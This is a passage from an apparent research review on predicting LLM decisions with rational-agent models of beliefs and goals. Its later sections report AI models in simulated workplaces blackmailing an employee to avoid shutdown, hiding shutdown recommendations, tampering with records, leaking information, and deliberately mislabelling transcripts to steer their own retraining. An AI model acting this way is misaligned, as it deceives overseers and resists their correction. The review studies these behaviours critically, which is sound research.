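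*When Do LLM Preferences Predict Downstream Behavior?* (Slama, Souly and colleagues, 2026) studied a wider range of behaviour. According to Zhou and Ackerman's summary, the models' preferences matched their donation advice and their pattern of refusals, but had mixed or no effects on task performance. The preferences seem to predict behaviour best when that behaviour is itself a judgement about the same things. In a multi-step task, they might help predict which charity an agent finally recommends, but not how carefully it does the research.

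### How the question changes the size of the gap

The stated-revealed gap is the mismatch between the values a model reports and the choices it makes in particular situations. Mahajan and colleagues measured it by ranking the 16 values twice for each model, once from direct comparisons and once from its choices in 3,000 written dilemmas.

| Neutral answers allowed in direct comparisons | Neutral answers allowed in dilemmas | Correlation between the rankings |
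|---|---|---|
| No | No | Varies widely between models |
| Yes | No | Higher for most models; for Llama-3.1-405B it rises from about 0.2 to about 0.7 |
| Yes | Yes | Near zero or negative for many models |

The researchers left neutral answers out of both rankings. In the direct comparisons, this removed pairs on which the model had no firm view, and the remaining pairs predicted its choices better. In the dilemmas, many models were neutral so often that too few firm choices remained for a reliable ranking. The near-zero correlations may therefore reflect a lack of data more than a conflict between what the models say and what they do.

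So there is no single gap to report for a model. The dilemmas are also hypothetical, and Wang, Lobanova and colleagues argue that hypothetical choices don't reveal preferences at all. The neutral answers may be the most informative part of the study for predicting agents, because an agent can often stop mid-task and ask the user, and a forced-choice ranking doesn't show when it will.

### Fitting values and errors together

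Another approach is to fit a model of behaviour to decisions that trade one value against another. Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) did this with medical decisions in *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?* They asked a language model for the probability that a patient had a condition and, separately, asked it to diagnose the condition, rule it out or defer the decision. They then used a Boltzmann policy to estimate how heavily the model weighed each kind of error.

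Suppose the loss is 1 for a false alarm, 4 for a missed illness and 0.5 for a deferral. At a 30% probability of illness, the expected loss is 0.7 for diagnosing, 1.2 for ruling out illness and 0.5 for deferring, so deferring is best. If the loss for deferring were 0.8, diagnosing would be best. The decisions at different probabilities therefore give information about the ratios between the losses.

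The fitted costs matched between 61% and 82% of each model's decisions, while the models' stated costs matched between 24% and 60%. This comparison favours the fitted costs because they were fitted to the same decisions. Some models also deferred nearly every time in some of the medical areas, so a rule that always predicts deferral would match nearly all of those decisions.

A harder test is to predict how a model's decisions will change when the prompt changes. Yamin and colleagues added the true probability to the prompt and used the fitted costs to predict how much each model's decisions would improve. The predicted and actual improvements correlated at −0.26, so larger predicted improvements tended to go with smaller actual ones. Stating a probability made the models act as if the cost of deferring had risen, even when the number was their own earlier estimate. When the researchers instead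 told the models which costs to use, the correlation was 0.56. Agents often get new numbers from tools, and their apparent values may shift when they do.

Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts (2026), in *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models*, come closest to fitting a full rational-agent model and testing it on new situations. Three open-weight models played games of one to five rounds with a scripted partner. In one game, players contribute to a shared fund. In another, they try to avert a collective loss, and in the third they harvest a resource that can run out. Apart from a constant scale, the utility function is

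$$U = \theta_m[(1-\theta_a)X + \theta_a Y] - \theta_{eq}|X-Y| + \theta_{env}E.$$

$X$ is the model's own earnings, $Y$ is the partner's earnings and $E$ is the effect on the environment. The weights $\theta$ measure how strongly money, the partner's share of it, equality and the environment affect the model's utility. Abels and colleagues also fitted β, a discount rate, the share of decisions made by looking only one step ahead, a tendency to repeat the last action and a rate of random lapses. Fits to bandit tasks and the prisoner's dilemma went wrong because they lacked terms like those for repeated actions and random lapses.

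They also estimated the same weights from 15 tests in which the model makes isolated choices, ten of them established and five of the researchers' own design. In these tests, the models weighted the partner's money about as much as their own, but in the games that weight was close to zero. The difference remained in the final round, where no planning is necessary, so short-sightedness can't explain it.

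Giving the models personas produced a similar mismatch. When the prompt told a model to care only about the environment, the average fitted environmental weight was 0.95 in the tests, 0.99 in the collective-loss game and 0.42 in the harvesting game. Predictions based on this instruction, which was the same in all three settings, would have been good for the first two and bad for the third.

Data from games predicted behaviour in other games better. Abels and colleagues fitted all the parameters in one game and used them, without refitting, to predict choices in another. They compared the predictions with those of a planner that was given the persona's intended values and almost never made mistakes. The transferred model matched or beat the planner's accuracy in most cases, and its probabilities were better calibrated in every transfer except from the harvesting game to the shared fund. Data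 from the collective-loss game best predicted choices in the other two.

Part of this advantage comes from the weak baseline. A planner that is nearly certain of every action scores very badly each time it is wrong, as the overconfident flight predictor did. A tougher baseline would be a rule such as "contributes what it usually contributes". Still, the result is evidence that values and habits inferred from several rounds of behaviour can carry over to a new task with different rules.

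The games were much simpler than most work with tools. The prompt stated all the rules, including how the partner would behave, so the researchers could compute what each action would lead to. A coding agent has to guess what a command will do and how long a test will take. Abels and colleagues warn that when researchers fit a model's choices, they may mistake its inaccurate expectations about a partner for preferences. An observer could make the same mistake with an agent's wrong expectations about a tool.

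## Experiments that predict decisions from an inferred belief

A coding agent that submits a change without testing it may care little about broken code, or may think the change is very unlikely to break anything. Smolin and Wilder reduce this ambiguity by stating the payoffs in most of their prompts and inferring only the belief. They then test whether that belief predicts an LLM's decisions. It predicts them well for the most capable LLMs, which is probably the strongest evidence yet that a rational-agent model can predict an LLM's choices.

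### One number per case

Every case in the study has a yes-or-no unknown, such as whether a patient has kidney disease. For each case, the statistical model represents the LLM's degree of belief that the answer is yes as a number $z$ between 0 and 1. The observer infers $z$ only from the LLM's answers to several prompts about the same case, whereas the maze studies used internal activity.

When a prompt asks for a probability, the statistical model treats the answer as a noisy reading of $z$. When a prompt asks for a decision, the probability that the LLM acts (for example, by recommending a test) follows

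$$\ln\frac{P(\text{act})}{1-P(\text{act})} = k\left[\ln\frac{z}{1-z}-\ln\frac{t}{1-t}\right].$$

The threshold $t$ is the belief at which the LLM acts half the time. The positive number $k$ sets how sharply the LLM switches at the threshold, similar to the rationality parameter β. Suppose the threshold is 1/3 and the belief is 1/2. The odds of the belief are 1 to 1, twice the threshold's odds of 1 to 2, so the odds of acting are $2^k$ to 1. The LLM acts 67% of the time if $k = 1$ and 94% of the time if $k = 4$.

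Two restrictions make it reasonable to call $z$ a belief. Acting must become more likely as $z$ rises, and $z$ must account for everything that the answers about a case have in common. Without restrictions on how $z$ leads to answers, a single number could encode any behaviour.

Smolin and Wilder tested nine models, from the small open-weight Gemma 3 4B to OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra, on 500 cases in each of three domains.

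| Domain | What the LLM sees | Unknown | Example of a decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kidney disease | A patient's profile from a US health survey | Does the patient have the disease? | Recommend screening |
| Werewolf, a game of hidden roles | The game so far, as one player sees it | Is a particular player a werewolf? | Vote to eliminate that player |
| Survey experiments | The materials shown to two groups | Is the average outcome higher in group A? | Prioritise A for a follow-up |

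Each case had 16 prompts. Three asked how likely the event was, one asked for a plain decision, and twelve asked for a decision under a stated rule. The researchers fitted the statistical model to some of the cases. In the remaining cases, they inferred $z$ from the three likelihood answers to predict the thirteen decisions, then inferred $z$ from the decisions to predict the likelihood answers.

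### Three ways to state the same decision

The twelve rules were four thresholds, each expressed in three ways. For a threshold of one third in the kidney domain, the versions were:

- **Threshold:** screen the patient if the probability $p$ of disease is at least 33.3%.
- **Bet:** gain 2 points if the patient has the disease and lose 1 point otherwise. The expected gain is $2p-(1-p)=3p-1$, which is positive when $p > 1/3$.
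- **Error cost:** missing a sick patient costs twice as much as screening a healthy one. The expected cost is $2p$ without screening and $1-p$ with it, so screening is cheaper when $p > 1/3$.

| Belief | Threshold rule | Expected gain from the bet | Expected cost with screening | Expected cost without screening |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | Don't screen | −0.25 | 0.75 | 0.50 |
| 40% | Screen | +0.20 | 0.60 | 0.80 |

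An agent that maximises expected value should therefore make the same choice under all three rules. GPT-5.6 Terra came close to doing so, and its fitted thresholds were near the instructed ones. Qwen3 32B was further off, and Gemma 3 4B further still. Weaker models often needed a stronger belief to accept a bet than to act under the other two rules. For example, a model that accepts this bet only when its belief is above 50%, but otherwise follows the instructed threshold, would screen a patient at a belief of 40% and decline the equivalent bet.

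Such a model may still be coherent. Smolin and Wilder point out that risk aversion could explain reluctance to bet, and a single belief can account for both answers if the thresholds differ. But an observer has to learn those thresholds from the model's past choices, because the prompt gives the wrong ones.

When no decision rule is given, a model that starts recommending screening once it believes a patient has a 10% chance of being sick acts as if missing a sick patient were nine times as bad as screening a healthy one.

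### How well the belief predicts

For the most capable models, the concordance index was about 0.8 to 0.95, and the predictions accounted for 60% to 90% of the variation in the answers. Scores broadly rose with general capability, and weaker models scored much lower. Adding a second hidden number per case, or allowing a more flexible link between belief and decision, did not detectably improve the results.

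For the best models, asking for a probability once gave the observer more than 90% of the above-chance ranking performance that it got from all the other answers together.

The statistical model behind these results had been fitted to other cases of the same kinds of decision. Smolin and Wilder also ran harder tests, using the threshold in the instructions instead of a separately fitted one. They fitted the model to two of the three framings and predicted decisions in the third, did the same with the domains, and then changed framing and domain together. For the most capable LLMs, concordance stayed close to 1 and the predictions still accounted for about 60% to 80% of the variation. For weaker LLMs, accuracy fell well below its level in the original test, as one would expect when an LLM's actual thresholds don't match its instructions.

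This result is stronger than the consistent choices in budget experiments, because the same inferred quantity predicts answers to different kinds of question. But the instructed thresholds were 5%, 10%, 20% and 33.3%, so the study doesn't test rules that require near-certainty. Such rules matter for agents, which might be told, for example, to delete a file only if it is at least 95% likely to be unused.

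### Beliefs that move with the stakes

Using a single $z$ per case makes sense only if the belief stays the same when the payoffs change. In *Training Language Models to Be Coherent Decision-Makers*, Yamin, Fernandes and colleagues (2026) found that small models' beliefs often change. They tested six open-weight models with at most 12 billion parameters on 200 cases, such as whether a student will drop out, with five pairs of error penalties and eight framings. Adding payoffs to the prompt, with the same evidence, shifted the models' stated probabilities by about 16 to 24 percentage points after allowing for sampling noise.

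When the models replied with only a probability and an action, between a quarter and a half of their actions were wrong given that probability. Step-by-step reasoning reduced that share to between 5% and 8% for three of the six models.

Yamin and colleagues then trained the models to keep their original belief and choose the action it implied. Models trained to answer without reasoning applied the rule about as well in unfamiliar subject areas as in familiar ones. But when the payoffs had an unfamiliar structure, 16% to 43% of their actions still contradicted their stated beliefs. Observers of small models should therefore be especially careful about applying a fitted decision rule when the stakes are described in a new way.

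### Is the stated belief the one behind the decision?

*When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* (Yamin, Tang and colleagues, 2026) introduces two ways to test a model's stated probability without knowing the model's utilities.

The first test, sufficiency, checks whether a model's decisions contain information that its stated probability leaves out. The model fails if, among patients to whom it gives a 30% chance of heart disease, those it diagnoses as ill turn out to be ill more often than the others. The second test, monotonicity, requires that as the stated probability rises, choices shift towards actions that are better if the patient is ill. Together the two tests are as strong as any such test can be, because if behaviour passes both, some near-rational agent that really held the stated belief would behave the same way. The class of near-rational agents here is broad and includes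 those with Boltzmann policies.

The tests covered GPT-5 with high and minimal reasoning, DeepSeek R1 and Llama 4 Scout, each in four medical domains. All 16 combinations failed the sufficiency test, but the size of the failure matters more for prediction. Adding the model's action to its stated probability reduced the error in predicting the patient's true condition by about 5% to 6% on average for GPT-5 and DeepSeek R1, and by 15% for Llama. There was only one clear violation of monotonicity.

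Some of the sufficiency failures may come from noise. The researchers asked for the probability and the decision in separate conversations. If each answer is a slightly noisy reading of the same belief, two readings provide more information about the patient than one, even when the model doesn't deliberately leave anything out of its stated probability. Smolin and Wilder, who pool many answers to estimate the belief, found average violations below 5% for highly capable models, though they used a different measure.

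### When confidence and action disagree

Other experiments seem to contradict the idea that beliefs guide LLMs' decisions. In *Knowing What You Know Is Not Enough* (Pal, Kitanovski and colleagues, 2025), seven models gave probabilities for questions from the forecasting site Metaculus and then bet on the same questions at market odds. Each model bet on the side its stated belief favoured in at most 79% of cases, and the GPT models bet on the opposite side in most cases.

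Yet an observer could have predicted a model's bets much better from its other bets than from its stated beliefs. When the researchers changed the utility function that the models were supposed to maximise, the direction of each model's bets correlated at about 90% with its earlier bets. One possible explanation is that the models backed the outcome they thought more likely, whatever the price. If a model believes "yes" has a 60% chance and the market price implies 80%, the profitable bet is on "no". Most of the models handled a practice bet on a fair coin correctly, but a fair coin has no more likely side, so the practice bet wouldn't have exposed this mistake.

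Pal and colleagues also gave the models a search tool and told them to use it only when unsure. Models generally searched more often when they were less confident, but the relationship was moderate, and close to zero for some combinations of model and confidence measure. These models, which included GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro, are now several generations old.

A second group of experiments let models decline to answer. If a correct answer earns 1 point, a wrong one loses $\lambda$ points and abstaining earns nothing, a model that maximises its expected score should answer only when its confidence is at least $\lambda/(1+\lambda)$. A penalty of 10 therefore requires 91% confidence, and a penalty of 100 requires 99%. *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reports that models almost never abstained at any penalty. On a benchmark of very hard questions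 with penalties of 10 or more, their choices matched the rule in only 12% to 62% of cases, depending on the model. Assuming that a model always answers would predict its choices far better than applying the rule to its stated confidence.

In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) measured models' confidence on 1,000 multiple-choice questions, then gave the models the option to abstain. Confidence predicted which questions the models declined, with an effect about ten times as large as those of the alternative explanations tested. Altering the internal activity of one model, Gemma 3 27B, to raise its confidence made it abstain less, and lowering its confidence made it abstain more.

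The two results are compatible if a model's confidence determines which questions it is most inclined to skip, but a penalty has little effect on how many it skips. In that case, an observer might accurately rank questions by how likely the model is to skip them and still badly misjudge how many it will skip. Wang and colleagues left the models to work out the confidence threshold from the penalty, whereas Kumaran and colleagues either told them to avoid unclear answers or stated a threshold directly.

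Reasoning seems to help newer models choose the best action once they have a probability. Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing and Improving Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models*, gave GPT-5.5 the probability and asked only for the best action. It chose reliably with medium reasoning, and correctly 87% to 90% of the time without reasoning. When it reasoned, it also made no consequential errors on the simplest tasks that required it to work out the probability itself.

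### Breaking the laws of probability

A model's probabilities can also conflict with one another. Suppose a model thinks there is a 40% chance that a news source is careful, and that a report from it has a 90% chance of being true if the source is careful and 50% if it is careless. The law of total probability then gives the report a chance of

$$0.4 \times 0.9 + 0.6 \times 0.5 = 66\%.$$

A model's answers violate the laws of probability if the probability it gives when asked directly differs from the one calculated from its other answers. *Latent Coherence* (Potash, 2026) reports this kind of check on seven recent models, with each probability asked for in a separate conversation. The direct and calculated answers differed by an average of 1.5 percentage points for GPT-6.1 Sol and 1.9 for Claude Opus 5.5. Claude Haiku 5.5, Gemini 3.8 Flash and DeepSeek V4-Pro had larger discrepancies that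 persisted when Potash reworded the questions, so noise alone doesn't explain them.

A model like this can still be predictable. Suppose it publishes any report it considers at least 70% likely to be true. If it always judges reports directly, it will reach 75% and publish, and an observer who has inferred that belief will predict correctly. The broken law makes this prediction fail only if some prompts lead the model to think about the source first, because it then reaches 66% and doesn't publish. At a threshold of 50%, it would publish either way.

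Conversely, a model could state flawless probabilities but ignore them when it acts. *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* includes a test much like Potash's, and the models that did well on the decision tests did not necessarily do well on this one.

Violations of Bayes' rule pose a more direct problem for inverse planning, which usually assumes that the agent updates its beliefs correctly. Chen, Jörke and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs are not (consistently) Bayesian*, compared several ways for LLMs to take in evidence. Some produced nearly Bayesian updates, while with others the models seemed to use a learned heuristic that often led to better results on the task. *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?* reports that larger and more capable pre-trained models follow the rule more closely. Until an observer knows how a particular agent updates its beliefs, it is safer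 to measure them after new evidence arrives than to calculate what they should be.

### One model, many runs

The same model can also reach different beliefs from the same evidence. Smolin and Wilder had Gemma 3 12B and DeepSeek V3.2 reason about 30 cases per domain without giving a number. They sampled five pieces of reasoning for each case, then asked for a probability five times after each piece. About half of the variation in the answers to a case came from differences in the reasoning.

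Suppose the stated probabilities for one case have a standard deviation of 10 percentage points. An observer who knows only the average over many runs will typically be off by about 10 points when predicting a new answer. Knowing the average answer that follows the new run's reasoning removes half the variance, which reduces the typical error to about 7 points. The remaining error comes from variation between answers that share the same reasoning.

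Differences in belief between runs change the predicted decision only if the beliefs fall on both sides of the threshold for acting. If three runs reach beliefs of 25%, 35% and 45%, only the last two should act when the threshold is 33%, but all three should act when it is 5%. To predict a new run's decision, the observer should therefore average over the beliefs that the run might reach, as inverse planning averages over possible goals.

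In a follow-up, the researchers asked all 16 questions after each of 20 pieces of reasoning per case. Answers from one run still helped predict decisions in another, which suggests that runs of the same model share much of their belief about a case. Answers from the same run as the decision generally predicted it better, sometimes much better. Both models are well below the frontier, and stronger models may vary more or less between runs.

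### From single decisions to agents

An agent's next command usually depends on more than the answer to one yes-or-no question. A coding agent may have a dozen possible explanations for a failing test, and a single number can't represent its beliefs about them. The value of opening a file also depends on what the agent plans to do afterwards. Smolin and Wilder say the next step for their method is tasks that involve more than a single decision.

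People also rarely give agents explicit payoffs. Yamin and colleagues withheld one or both error costs from small models and inserted irrelevant text instead. When the untrained models answered without reasoning, they correctly identified which costs were present or missing in only 11% to 43% of cases. If an agent fills in missing payoffs with its own assumptions, the observer has to infer its utilities as well as its beliefs, which restores the ambiguity that stated payoffs removed.

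Smolin and Wilder's main scores, concordance and the share of variation explained, also don't measure whether their predictions are calibrated. Their statistical model produces probabilities, so the same data could be used to check this. Whether the LLM's own beliefs are calibrated is a separate question, because an LLM can act consistently on badly calibrated beliefs (*Confident at the moment of action*, 2026). For example, if it overestimates every risk by the same amount, its decisions may still be easy to predict.

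An agent's beliefs may change during a long run. *From Drift to Coherence* finds that a model's beliefs drift at first when it repeatedly answers the same question and can see its earlier answers. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* finds that several frontier models become more overconfident about their chances of success as they work through multi-step tasks. A belief inferred at the start of such a task could therefore lead to wrong predictions of when the agent will later stop, ask for help or check its work.

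## Experiments that change the prompt, the tools or the situation

If an agent acts on a goal, some changes to its situation should alter what it does and others should not. A booking agent that wants low prices should react to a change in the fare but not to a new logo on the search page. Researchers can test such predictions without knowing the agent's exact utilities. They change one feature of a prompt, a tool or a simulated workplace at a time and check whether the behaviour shifts in the predicted direction.

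### Which changes should matter

Suppose an office assistant finds a message that recommends switching it off, and it could delete the message. Let $G$ be what it gains by staying on, $e$ the probability that the deletion would keep it on, and $C$ the cost of deleting, such as the risk of discovery. Deleting is then worth $eG - C$ more than doing nothing, and a Boltzmann policy gives

$$\ln\frac{P(\text{delete})}{1-P(\text{delete})} = \beta\,(eG - C).$$

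Adding a human reviewer raises $C$, so the agent should delete the message less often. Removing the threat sets $G$ to 0. If a colleague has already forwarded the message, deleting it achieves nothing, so $e$ is 0 and the agent should behave as if there were no threat. The date and the amount of unrelated email don't appear in the formula, so changing them should not affect what the agent does.

The table compares this agent with one that misbehaves more after reading something alarming. It assumes that β = 1, $G$ = 3 and $C$ = 2, and that a deletion is either certain to work or certain to fail.

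| | Threat, deletion works | Threat, deletion is useless | No threat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent that wants to stay on | 73% | 12% | 12% |
| Agent that reacts to alarming text | 73% | 73% | 12% |

An experiment that only adds and removes the threat can't tell these agents apart, but one that also makes the deletion useless can.

A change that looks irrelevant may still alter a rational agent's behaviour by changing its beliefs. For example, a later date might imply that a deadline has passed. If an agent ignores the date, that is little evidence that it has any particular goal, because we would expect the same behaviour under nearly every goal.

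### What a single scenario can show

In 2025, Anthropic researchers reported that models took harmful actions in simulated workplaces. In the best-known simulation, a model found out from company email that an employee was having an affair and used this as blackmail to avoid being shut down. The blackmail alone does not show that the model had survival as a goal.

Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues (2025), in *Lessons from a Chimp*, argue that this kind of evidence can't support such a conclusion. They note that the scenario, as its designers acknowledged, closed off other ways for the model to meet its goal and put it under strong pressure. The result shows that models can produce blackmail, but it is little evidence of how often they would do so in a less contrived situation.

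They compare research on AI scheming, the covert pursuit of unwanted goals, with attempts in the 1970s to teach apes language. The ape researchers collected impressive anecdotes, such as a chimpanzee signing "water bird" on seeing a swan, without working out how often such signs would occur by chance. The psychologist Herbert Terrace later recorded every session with a chimpanzee called Nim and found that the trainers had been unwittingly prompting the right signs.

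Summerfield and colleagues criticise the scheming literature for relying on anecdotes, lacking hypotheses and control conditions, having no clear theory of what would count as evidence, and describing results in exaggerated mental terms. In one study, for example, researchers instructed models to answer certain questions wrongly, and the models did, as one would expect from any model that follows instructions.

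Summerfield and colleagues also suggest a useful control. Some models waver when they are told both to finish a task and to shut down. Researchers could instead tell a model to recommend dessert A and also tell it that dessert B is better. If it wavers just as much, conflicting instructions explain the behaviour without a wish to survive. They say the field needs better methods because the risk of scheming is important.

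Someone who read only one transcript from a newer scenario could easily infer the wrong goal. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) placed GPT-5.5 on the laptop of a fictional founder who is closing a company and has paid himself $35,000 from its funds. In one run the model removed the payment from the company's records at the founder's request. In another it refused to send investors a misleading notice. In a third it sent the notice, found stronger evidence of fraud, then told the company's lawyer and warned the investors, although the founder had told it to stop.

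Neither a goal of obeying the user, which the first transcript alone might suggest, nor a goal of protecting investors, which the third alone might suggest, predicts what the model did in all three runs. GPT-5.5 tampered with the records in 13 of 20 runs. Its beliefs may explain part of the difference in behaviour, since it warned the investors only after finding the stronger evidence.

Small changes to a scenario can also change how often a behaviour appears. In another scenario, an AI assistant discovers that its company is about to publish a misleading safety result. Claude Opus 4.5 sent confidential information outside the company in none of 20 runs of the final version, but did so more often in early versions, in which a human colleague played a more active part. Lynch and colleagues warn that they searched for interesting failures and adapted scenarios to particular models, so their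 rates don't rank models fairly.

### Twelve factors in eleven workplaces

In April 2026 the UK AI Security Institute published a much larger test, *Propensity Inference* (Järviniemi, Makins and colleagues). The researchers built 11 simulated workplaces in which an agent could do something its users wouldn't approve of, such as hiding a message that recommends discontinuing the agent or marking a security alert as spam. They varied 12 factors independently and collected 628,653 samples from 23 models.

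| Factors they call strategic | Factors they call non-strategic |
|---|---|
| The system prompt gives the agent a goal | Instruction to avoid unwanted actions |
| The agent's goal conflicts with people's goals | Instruction to act independently or to consult people |
| The agent faces replacement or restriction | Instruction about how to reason |
| People will review its actions | Amount of unrelated content |
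| The unsanctioned act would work | Date |
| People can read its reasoning | Name of the tag around its reasoning |

They fitted a logistic regression, in which each factor $F_i$ adds an amount $c_i(F_i)$ to the log-odds of an unsanctioned act:

$$\ln\frac{P(\text{act})}{1-P(\text{act})} = b + c_1(F_1) + \dots + c_{12}(F_{12}).$$

The intercept $b$ sets the base rate for each model in each workplace. The exponential of a difference in $c_i$ is an odds ratio, the number by which a change in that factor multiplies the odds. An odds ratio of 2 raises a rate of 1% to about 2%, 33% to 50%, or 96% to 98%. If the base rate is 10%, the odds are 1 to 9, and two changes with odds ratios of 2 and 3 together raise them to 6 to 9, which is a rate of 40%.

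To compare the two groups of factors, Järviniemi and colleagues measured how much each improved the fit over a regression with intercepts only. If the strategic factors alone improve the log-likelihood by $S$, the non-strategic ones by $N$ and all twelve by $A$, the strategic share is

$$\frac{S - N + A}{2A}.$$

This share is the average of the credit the strategic factors get when added first, $S/A$, and when added last, $(A-N)/A$. With gains of $S=60$, $N=50$ and $A=100$, the share is 55%.

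The strategic share was slightly over half overall, and between 30% and 70% for most of the 17 models with conclusive data. It showed no clear trend with capability across four groups of models. The most capable group included GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5. The researchers say it is unclear whether a share of about half is high or low.

Järviniemi and colleagues call their division into strategic and non-strategic factors a crude first step and a judgement call, so the result does not show that half of the behaviour is rational. One of the non-strategic factors includes the instruction "Do not take actions you believe Marcus would not want you to take." An agent whose goal is to help Marcus has good reason to follow it. In the formula for the office assistant, such an instruction raises the cost $C$. Giving the agent a goal in the system prompt counts as strategic, but an agent that merely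 follows instructions would respond to that too.

The factors with the largest individual effects were a stated goal, a goal conflict, instructions to avoid unwanted actions and instructions about independence. Three of these four are instructions in the system prompt, so a simple rule that the agent follows its prompt would predict much of the pattern. In 92% of the cases where a stated goal or a goal conflict had a clear effect, it increased unsanctioned behaviour. Threats had a less consistent effect, which is a reason to be cautious about inferring self-preservation from the blackmail scenario.

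Changing the name of the reasoning tag made very little difference, as any goal-based model would predict. Adding unrelated content increased unsanctioned behaviour in Anthropic's models, reduced it in Meta's and had almost no effect on Google's. A goal-based model could fit these results only by assuming that the added content changes what the agent notices or believes.

Whether the act would work had only a small effect on the models' behaviour. Järviniemi and colleagues take this as some evidence that salient parts of the story drive the behaviour more than its consequences do. They add that the models may not have understood that the act was futile, because the clues were often subtle. In one case, the agent could withhold an email, and the clue was a calendar entry showing that its user would meet the recipient later that day. Descriptions of the goal conflicts, by contrast, often took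 up several paragraphs.

The regression also doesn't test one prediction of the office-assistant model. That model multiplies the gain by the chance of success, so a threat should matter only if the act could work. The regression adds the effects of the two factors separately, so it can't show this pattern. The researchers varied the factors independently and published their transcripts, so someone else could test for it.

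A large effect may also reflect ordinary caution. More capable models tended to react more strongly to goal conflicts, and the effect was particularly large for the Claude 4.5 models in a workplace scenario where the user asks for an urgent email about a purchase of computer chips. These models almost always sent the email when there was no conflict, but often asked the user for clarification first when there was one. Asking counted as unsanctioned because the email was urgent.

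### Avoiding circular analysis

In the first versions of these workplaces, the models hardly ever misbehaved, so Järviniemi and colleagues had to revise the scenarios until the models did. Revising scenarios this way can make an irrelevant factor appear to affect behaviour. Suppose researchers reword a scenario that includes a threat to the agent until the agent misbehaves. They then remove the threat, and the agent behaves well. The threat may still have been irrelevant, because the researchers chose wording that led to misbehaviour when the threat was present, and almost any change could undo that effect.

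To keep the wording from favouring threats over any other factor, they tested each revision on random combinations of the twelve factors and on randomly chosen models, aiming for revisions that raised the average rate of bad behaviour across combinations. This makes the comparison between factors fairer, but the workplaces still produce bad behaviour unusually often.

Some models also wrote in their reasoning that they might be in a test. Among the Claude 4.5 models, adding oversight or changing whether the act would work changed how often they wrote this about as much as adding a threat did. A change meant to alter only the consequences of an act may therefore also alter the agent's belief about whether the situation is real.

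The study predicts changes in a rate better than the rate itself. GPT-5 never misbehaved in ten of the eleven workplaces but did so in 30% of samples in the other. Claude Haiku 4.5's rates ranged from 0% to 89%. The regression accounts for these differences through its intercepts, so an observer would need new data to estimate the base rate in a twelfth workplace.

### Reversing the consequences of a label

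Lynch and colleagues ran a cleaner test of whether consequences affect models' behaviour. They gave models transcripts in which Claude Sonnet 4.6 had refused an operator's instruction, either to help with experiments meant to distress AI systems or to support mass surveillance. The models had to label whether Claude had followed the instruction. Because Claude had refused, "compliant" was the wrong label. The researchers kept the 18 transcripts the same and changed only what the prompt said about how the labels would be used.

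| Use of the labels | Wrong labels, Claude Opus 4.8 | Wrong labels, Claude Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|
| Train future models against behaviour labelled "non-compliant" | 74.4% | 85.6% |
| No use stated | 18.9% | 27.8% |
| Train future models against behaviour labelled "compliant" | 3.3% | 16.7% |

A model with the goal of preserving the refusals would produce this order, because the label that would train future models not to refuse is the correct one in the first row and the wrong one in the last row. For Opus 4.8, the first use multiplied the odds of a wrong label by about 12 compared with no stated use, and the reversed use divided them by about 7. A Boltzmann policy predicts that these two factors are equal if the two stakes are equally large. With only 90 answers per condition, the data are compatible with that prediction.

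This is much better evidence for a goal than a single transcript, because the goal predicts what happens when the consequences are reversed. The result also appeared in a longer task, in which a model audited another model and then labelled the audited model's behaviour. Claude Opus 4.6 gave the wrong label in all ten runs with the original consequences and in none with the reversed ones.

The goal alone still doesn't determine the behaviour. When the researchers tightened the definition of "non-compliant" to explicitly cover ethical refusals, Opus 4.8 gave the correct label 92.2% of the time, even though training on that label would still discourage refusals. Mythos Preview mostly declined to give a label. To predict this, an observer would also need to assume that the agent is reluctant to give plainly false answers, and to know how much room the instructions leave for interpretation.

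The token limit also made a large difference. Opus 4.8 gave the wrong label in 50.0% of cases with a limit of about 10,000 tokens and in 74.4% with about 32,000, because the lower limit cut off some answers before the model reached a label. The stated use had much less effect on models from other developers, but the transcripts featured refusals that Claude models may be especially likely to defend. Transcripts about other subjects might produce the same effect in other models.

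### Adding up goals and harms

If goals govern choices, we should be able to measure how much weight a model gives to each of two things separately, then predict what it does when they conflict. Jaipersaud and Creager (2026) tried this in *Characterizing When Language Models Take Harmful Actions to Protect Their Assigned Goals*, using Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, an open-weight model well behind the current frontier. They paired each of 14 goals with each of 18 harms to make 252 conflicts. In each conflict, the model must either do the harm to preserve the goal or refuse and lose the goal.

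1. They asked which of two goals would be worse to lose, for every pair of goals, and fitted an importance score $u$ to each one. The probability of choosing goal $i$ over goal $j$ is $1/(1+\exp(u_j-u_i))$, a Boltzmann policy with two options.
2. They did the same for the harms, which ranged up to 100 deaths, to get severity scores.
3. They asked the model to resolve each conflict with a single token, and measured $D$, the logit for doing the harm minus the logit for refusing.
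4. They fitted $D \approx \alpha + \beta_G G - \beta_H H$ to some of the conflicts, where $G$ and $H$ are the standardised importance and severity scores, and predicted $D$ for the others.

The prediction combining importance and severity accounted for 55.8% of the variation in held-out conflicts, compared with 23.4% for importance alone and 30.2% for severity alone. It did almost as well when the goal or harm had not appeared in any of the fitted conflicts. This is a success for the rational-agent approach because the scores came from questions that never set a goal against a harm.

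Letting the effect of a goal depend on the harm barely improved the prediction. But giving each goal and harm its own fitted effect, instead of deriving the effect from its score, raised the figure to 81.0%. So individual goals and harms influence the choice in stable ways that the model's own ranking of their importance doesn't capture.

The researchers then tested whether the single-token answer predicts a tool call. After the answer, they asked the model to act by calling one of two tools. They sometimes inserted an answer themselves, so they could see what followed a choice the model would rarely make. It did the harm 98.1% of the time after a harmful answer and 3.4% of the time after a refusal. If $w$ is the probability of a harmful answer, the probability of a harmful tool call is therefore about

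$$0.034 + 0.947\,w.$$

Letting these two constants vary with the strength of the model's preference and the type of conflict hardly improved the predictions. The model thus carried out whichever answer was in its record, even one that someone else had put there. In this setting, an observer who can read the record can predict the next tool call without inferring the model's preference. The preference matters for predicting which answer the model will give.

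### Refusing and never deciding

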